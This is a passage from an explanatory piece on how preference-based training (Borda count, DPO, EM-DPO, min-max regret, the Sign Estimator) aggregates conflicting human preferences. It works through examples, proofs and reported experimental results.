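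Borda count loses information about how strongly people feel. Type B's gap of 3 already gives the short summary 95% of that type's votes against the medium one, so a gap of 30 could add only five more percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the case in which people always pick the answer they like more, so each person contributes only the answer's percentile in their own ranking. This is how a mild preference among high-income students can outweigh the serious needs of low-income ones in the Pell Grant example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

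The two orders agree under some conditions, for example when people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer. Disagreement concentrated on a few controversial answers violates this condition.

Borda count also gives annotators, like voters in an election, a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites Borda count as the most notable voting rule that preference training implements when its designers meant to stay neutral.

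The same rule applies when a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without recording which is which. Each objective's share of the comparisons then acts as its weight, but the weight applies to win rates rather than rewards.

### Rankings that depend on the other answers

An answer's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes two equally common types of user and three answers. Type A gives the answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third.

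If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer also has the highest Borda count. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer overtakes the second. The second answer beats the first just 50.2% of the time. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time, so the first gains on the second as comparisons with the third become more common.

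Collecting more data from the same source won't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. In practice, the alternatives come from the model the developer used to generate answers, so switching models could reverse the ranking of two old answers even if nobody has changed their mind about either.

The order also depends on how consistently people choose. With equal sampling, the first answer ranks highest. If all the rewards were halved, people would choose less consistently and the second answer would rank highest, even though the order of the average rewards would stay the same.

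The paper looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers grouped people by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. With equal sampling, the third option had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the sampling between options changed which option had the highest Borda count.

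Some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling was enough. The surveys contain no pairwise comparisons, so the researchers calculated them from the estimated rewards.

### What two-way choices hide

A developer who doesn't want Borda count might try to recover the different preferences from the pooled data and then combine them some other way. In the example of the manager's plan, half the users preferred direct advice and half preferred indirect advice, but the pooled data showed only that each answer won 50% of comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the different preferences can't be recovered when each person makes only one choice between two answers.

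Their proof assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum b · ψ(x, y), where ψ lists the features of an answer and b lists that person's weights, which can be negative. Half the population has weights b and the other half has −b. For any two answers to a prompt, let z = b · (ψ(A) − ψ(B)), the reward gap for the first half. Then

P(A beats B) = ½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of answers and every b. The data would look the same if both halves felt twice as strongly, or if nobody had any preference at all.

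The cancellation also occurs when the split is uneven. If 60% of people have weights b and 40% have −b, A wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2σ(z). The probability is the same if 20% have weights b and 80% are indifferent. Two-way choices show how many more people have b than −b, but not how many have either.

A company would want to treat these populations differently, because a divided workforce might need two assistants, while an indifferent one would be happy with either. A larger dataset wouldn't help the company tell them apart if each person still made only one choice between two options.

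### A third answer

Suppose the users in the workplace example choose among the direct answer A, the indirect answer B, and a third answer C, which recommends speaking to the manager alone and lies halfway between A and B. The half of users who prefer directness give A, C and B rewards of 1.1, 0 and −1.1, so they still choose A over B 90% of the time. For the other half, the rewards for A and B are swapped.

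Direct users now choose A 69% of the time, C 23% and B 8%. Across both halves, A and B get 38% each and C gets 23%. In an indifferent population, each would get 33%, so the two populations no longer look alike. C's share is low because most people's favourite is A or B, not because they consider C a bad answer. In two-way comparisons, C would tie with both A and B.

This works because the effect has the same sign for both halves. When the reward gaps are small, C's share falls below one third by about a ninth of the average squared gap between C and either end. Squares are never negative, so opposite preferences can't cancel.

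The developer has to keep the three-way choices intact. Many training pipelines accept only pairs, so a developer might split a choice of A into "A beat B" and "A beat C". In this example, C would then lose 62.5% of its recorded comparisons with A, and training would treat a divided population as one that dislikes C.

The general result comes from economics, where researchers use the same model to study how consumers choose products. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices among several options can reveal the whole distribution of people's weights. As Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem, each person only needs to pick a favourite once, from at least three answers, if the number of people is unlimited. But the theorem's conditions aren't all equally plausible for language models.

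The answers' features must take every combination of values in some small region around zero. This is a weaker requirement than in earlier proofs in economics, which needed features with an enormous range. It is still hard to meet for text, because adding a warning to an answer also makes it longer, and a language model may represent an answer with thousands of numbers that never vary independently. The requirement is more plausible for a short list of features, such as directness and length, that a developer can vary deliberately.

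People's weights must also be independent of the prompts and answers they see. A developer can arrange this in a study by assigning the prompts and answers at random. This condition fails when people write their own prompts, because a nurse and a novelist will ask different questions and also want different answers.

Finally, very extreme weights must be rare enough. If m_l is the average of ‖b‖ to the power l, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This is the Carleman condition, and it ensures that these and similar averages determine the distribution uniquely. It is the least worrying of the conditions because normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it, as does any distribution with a maximum strength of preference.

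The theorem also assumes that the choice model is correct. If people pick C, the middle option, because it feels safe, its share will rise and the workforce will look less divided than it is.

### Many choices from one person

Two-way choices can be enough to learn a person's weights if that person makes many of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a person picks answer A over answer B with probability p, their reward for A exceeds their reward for B by log(p / (1 − p)). Each pair of answers therefore gives one linear equation in that person's weights. With d features, d pairs with linearly independent feature differences are enough to solve for all the weights.

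Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this requires many judgments from each person. With the 4,096 numbers that LoRe starts from, a person would have to judge at least 4,096 suitable pairs, and the true number is higher because one choice doesn't reveal p. PReF and LoRe avoid needing so many judgments by first learning a few shared components.

Detecting that a population is divided takes far less data. The earlier workplace example used ten choices per user, but two are enough. In the divided workforce, 82% of users (0.9² + 0.1²) would choose the same style both times, compared with 50% in an indifferent workforce.

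### The test with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of three-way choices on simulated users. Their dataset, MPI, contains 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of the five standard personality traits. The researchers created three types of user by giving each type a weight for every trait. Type 1 (30% of users) likes phrases associated with openness and extraversion and dislikes those associated with neuroticism. Type 2 (30%) has the opposite weights. Type 3 (40%) likes phrases associated with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

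Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately each method ranked phrases for each type. As in the test on four countries, the researchers scored each method on each type using whichever of the method's policies suited that type best.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| K-means, then DPO, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
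| K-means, then DPO, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

In two-way data, the preferences of types 1 and 2 cancel, so together these users, 60% of the total, look indifferent. Plain DPO can then learn only type 3's preference. As this predicts, it serves type 3 better than any other method that lacks the true labels, but does little better than guessing for types 1 and 2.

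Three-way choices improved EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for type 1 and 3.4 for type 2, but reduced it by 1.7 for type 3. Average accuracy, weighted by each type's share of users, rose from 58.0% to 60.4%. Plain DPO also scored 58.0%, and training with the true types scored 74.4%, so EM-DPO with three-way choices closed only about 15% of the gap between them.

Some of that gain may be unrelated to identifiability, because choosing the best of three phrases gives the model two comparisons to learn from instead of one. K-means, which doesn't use the theorem, also improved with three-way choices, by about 1.2 points overall.

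Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's average reward margin from 0.12 to 0.15 for type 1, from 0.13 to 0.42 for type 2, and from 0.59 to 0.73 for type 3. Type 3's margin rose while its accuracy fell, which is another reason not to assume that a larger margin means a better model. For type 1, K-means with three-way choices had a larger margin (0.25) than EM-DPO did.

Unlike the theorem, which describes what can be learned from unlimited data, the experiment measured how much one algorithm recovered from a limited sample. The experiment does not show whether a better algorithm or a much larger sample would have come closer to the true types.

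### Why anonymous choices don't reveal the average

A developer who wants a single policy might need only the average reward, not the whole distribution of preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, in general, anonymous choices between two answers aren't enough even to rank answers by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for people who always choose the answer they like more.

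In the Pell Grant example, two populations with opposite average preferences can produce the same comparison results. Suppose an answer that leaves out the grant beats one that mentions it in 60% of comparisons. Everybody might slightly prefer to leave it out, with a reward gap of 0.4. Or 80% of students might prefer to leave it out by 1.1, while 20% want it included by 6. The second population also produces about 60%, because the 80% choose to leave it out three times in four and the rest almost never do. But its average gap is 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.32, so mentioning the grant gives the higher average reward.

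Like regret, though, the average gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

If the developer knows that certain pairs of labels came from the same person, DPO can at least take account of disagreement. Let m be the average reward gap between two answers and V the variance of that gap across people. Then

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m) × V

Plain DPO uses only the first term. When m is positive, the second derivative σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement lowers A's win rate toward 50%. A model that leaves out this effect will estimate a large but disputed advantage as a small one.

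The paper also proves that, without information about the annotators, no standard estimation method can consistently recover V. With linked labels, the developer trains a second model to predict the probability that one person would make two given choices. If the developer enters the same comparison twice, the model gives the average of p², where p is a person's probability of choosing A. Subtracting the square of the average p leaves the variance of p, and dividing that by σ′(m)² gives an estimate of V. No annotator has to answer the same question twice, because the model generalises from pairs of different questions.

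The estimate is rough when people disagree strongly. In the divided workforce, p is 0.9 for half the users and 0.1 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16. Dividing by σ′(0)² = 0.0625 gives an estimate of 2.6, but the true variance of the reward gaps is 4.8.

The researchers tried the correction in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. Plain DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the best policy favoured those on either side. The corrected version also favoured the sides, and came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory calls for. They didn't test it on a language model.

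### Labels from every type

With much richer data, DPO can learn the policy that is best for the average reward. Suppose there are equally many users of each type, and one person of every type judges each pair of answers. The developer keeps only the unanimous comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the types' reward gaps)

In a version of the Pell Grant example with equally many high- and low-income students, the gaps are 1.1 and −6, which sum to −4.9. When the two representatives agree, the odds in favour of leaving out the grant are therefore exp(−4.9), or about 1 to 134. The sum is the average gap multiplied by the number of types, so a small change to the DPO loss recovers the average.

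This throws away a lot of data. If each type were equally likely to choose either answer, three types would agree on 25% of comparisons and ten types on 0.2%. The paper proves that some waste is unavoidable. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one must ignore comparisons on which the types disagree. (The proof covers losses that depend on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.)

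For the test on a language model, the researchers relabelled Anthropic's comparisons with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test comparisons, and the unanimous version agreed on 71.7%. For separate reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the new method didn't lose any pairs to disagreement. With a fixed number of labels, it would have had fewer comparisons to learn from.

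Another proposed route, for developers who can identify the types, is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data with the average, and run ordinary DPO. This uses every comparison but requires training and storing several reward models.

### Does the affine result rule out min-max regret?

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also argues that the average is close to the only sensible target. Comparisons can't show where zero is on anyone's reward scale, so a rule for combining rewards should produce the same ranking if the developer adds a constant to all of one type's rewards. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, such a rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The average is the affine rule that weights people equally. Maximising the lowest reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, doesn't meet the requirement because adding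 a constant to one type's rewards can change the ranking.

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to build a single policy. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't affect this criterion, because the constant cancels out of the type's regret. But the largest regret isn't an affine function of the rewards.

This does not contradict the proof, which covers only rules that score an answer using the rewards for that answer alone. Regret also uses the rewards for the answers that each type could have had instead. The paper acknowledges the same exception for Borda count, which satisfies the consistency requirement but compares each answer with others.

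Using those comparisons has a drawback for min-max regret, because adding an answer can change its choice between two others. Suppose types 1 and 2 give answer P rewards of 4 and 0, and answer Q rewards of 2 and 3. If the developer must pick one answer, P's largest regret is 3 and Q's is 2, so Q is better. Now add answer R, with rewards of 10 and −10. Type 1 could now have had 10, so the largest regrets become 6 for P, 8 for Q and 13 for R. The choice switches from Q to P, although neither type's rewards for P and Q have changed. Regret depends on which answers are available but, unlike Borda count, not on how often they appeared in the data.

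The affine result is therefore a good reason to reject MaxMin-RLHF's rule, unless something else fixes the zero of each scale, but it is not a reason to reject min-max regret. Choosing between min-max regret and the average is a decision about fairness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* calls the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accepts that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Min-max regret is difficult to use in practice because it requires the rewards of each type, which anonymous two-way choices don't provide.

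### The Sign Estimator

The impossibility proofs for the average allow people's rewards to take any values. With stronger assumptions, anonymous comparisons can reveal more. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a method that recovers the order of the average rewards without knowing who made any choice.

Suppose first that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the dataset includes pairs of answers with very small differences in every direction. Near a tie, the curve σ is almost a straight line, so A's win rate is about ½ plus a quarter of the average reward gap. In the second Pell Grant population, a version of the answer that made a tenth of the change, with a tenth of the effect on everybody's reward, would win 49.3% of comparisons, correctly showing that the average reward gap is negative. But the developer would need about 20,000 such comparisons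 to distinguish 49.3% from 50% at two standard errors, and it may not be possible to make so small a change when the change is mentioning a grant.

Aouad and colleagues add a symmetry assumption that makes every comparison useful. For everyone whose reward gap is above the average by some amount, someone else's is below it by the same amount. If t is the average gap and e is a person's deviation from it, A's win rate is the average of σ(t + e) across people. When t is zero, the positive and negative deviations cancel and the win rate is exactly 50%. The win rate rises with t, so A wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher.

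Normally distributed weights, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy this condition. The Sign Estimator selects the reward function whose preferred answer matches the recorded choice as often as possible. It counts each comparison as right or wrong and ignores the margin, whereas ordinary reward-model training also fits the percentages.

Matching percentages distorts the result because no single reward function can reproduce them for a mixed population. For a simple case with normally distributed feature differences, Aouad and colleagues show that ordinary training counts each person's weights in proportion to the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick a given answer. That variance is 0.25 for someone who picks either answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks one 99% of the time. Under this formula, once someone is very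 decisive, doubling their weights halves the importance those weights get, so the person's influence stops growing but doesn't vanish. The paper draws the stronger conclusion that training ignores the most decisive people in the limit.

The Sign Estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length. This is enough for training a policy, since multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, and the developer must choose β anyway. Under some further conditions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For general methods that estimate the whole distribution of weights, the rate is closer to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

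Finding the exact best match is computationally intractable in general, so the method replaces the right-or-wrong count with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. A developer can use this in an existing pipeline by replacing the loss function.

The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 "digital twins", language-model simulations of real Americans who had each answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer either answer in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a weight vector to each twin, treated these vectors as the true weights, and generated choices from them. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for ordinary training and 41° for the Sign Estimator. The estimated weights disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs for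 ordinary training and 8% for the Sign Estimator.

The fitted weights weren't constrained to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. It also beat the clustering algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF, even though that algorithm had access to the users' identities. Clustering users into two groups improved on ordinary training, but using three or five groups did worse than using two. The twins disagreed fairly mildly, though. Two twins' probabilities of choosing an answer differed by 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers exaggerated the disagreement, the Sign Estimator's advantage grew. *The Sign Estimator*, the version published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, also reports better predictions than ordinary training on real human feedback.

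Symmetry fails in the same cases where Borda count looks worst. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with a population in which 70% prefer one option by 1 point and 30% strongly prefer the alternative. If the minority's gap is 10 points, the average favours the alternative by 2.3 points. Ordinary training chooses the majority's option because it wins 51% of comparisons, and the Sign Estimator would choose it for the same reason. The estimator would also prefer the medium summary and leave out the Pell Grant.

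Even when the assumption holds, the method produces only one ranking. The divided workforce is symmetric, with an average gap of zero between direct and indirect advice, so the Sign Estimator would correctly rate the two equally, although nearly every user clearly prefers one.
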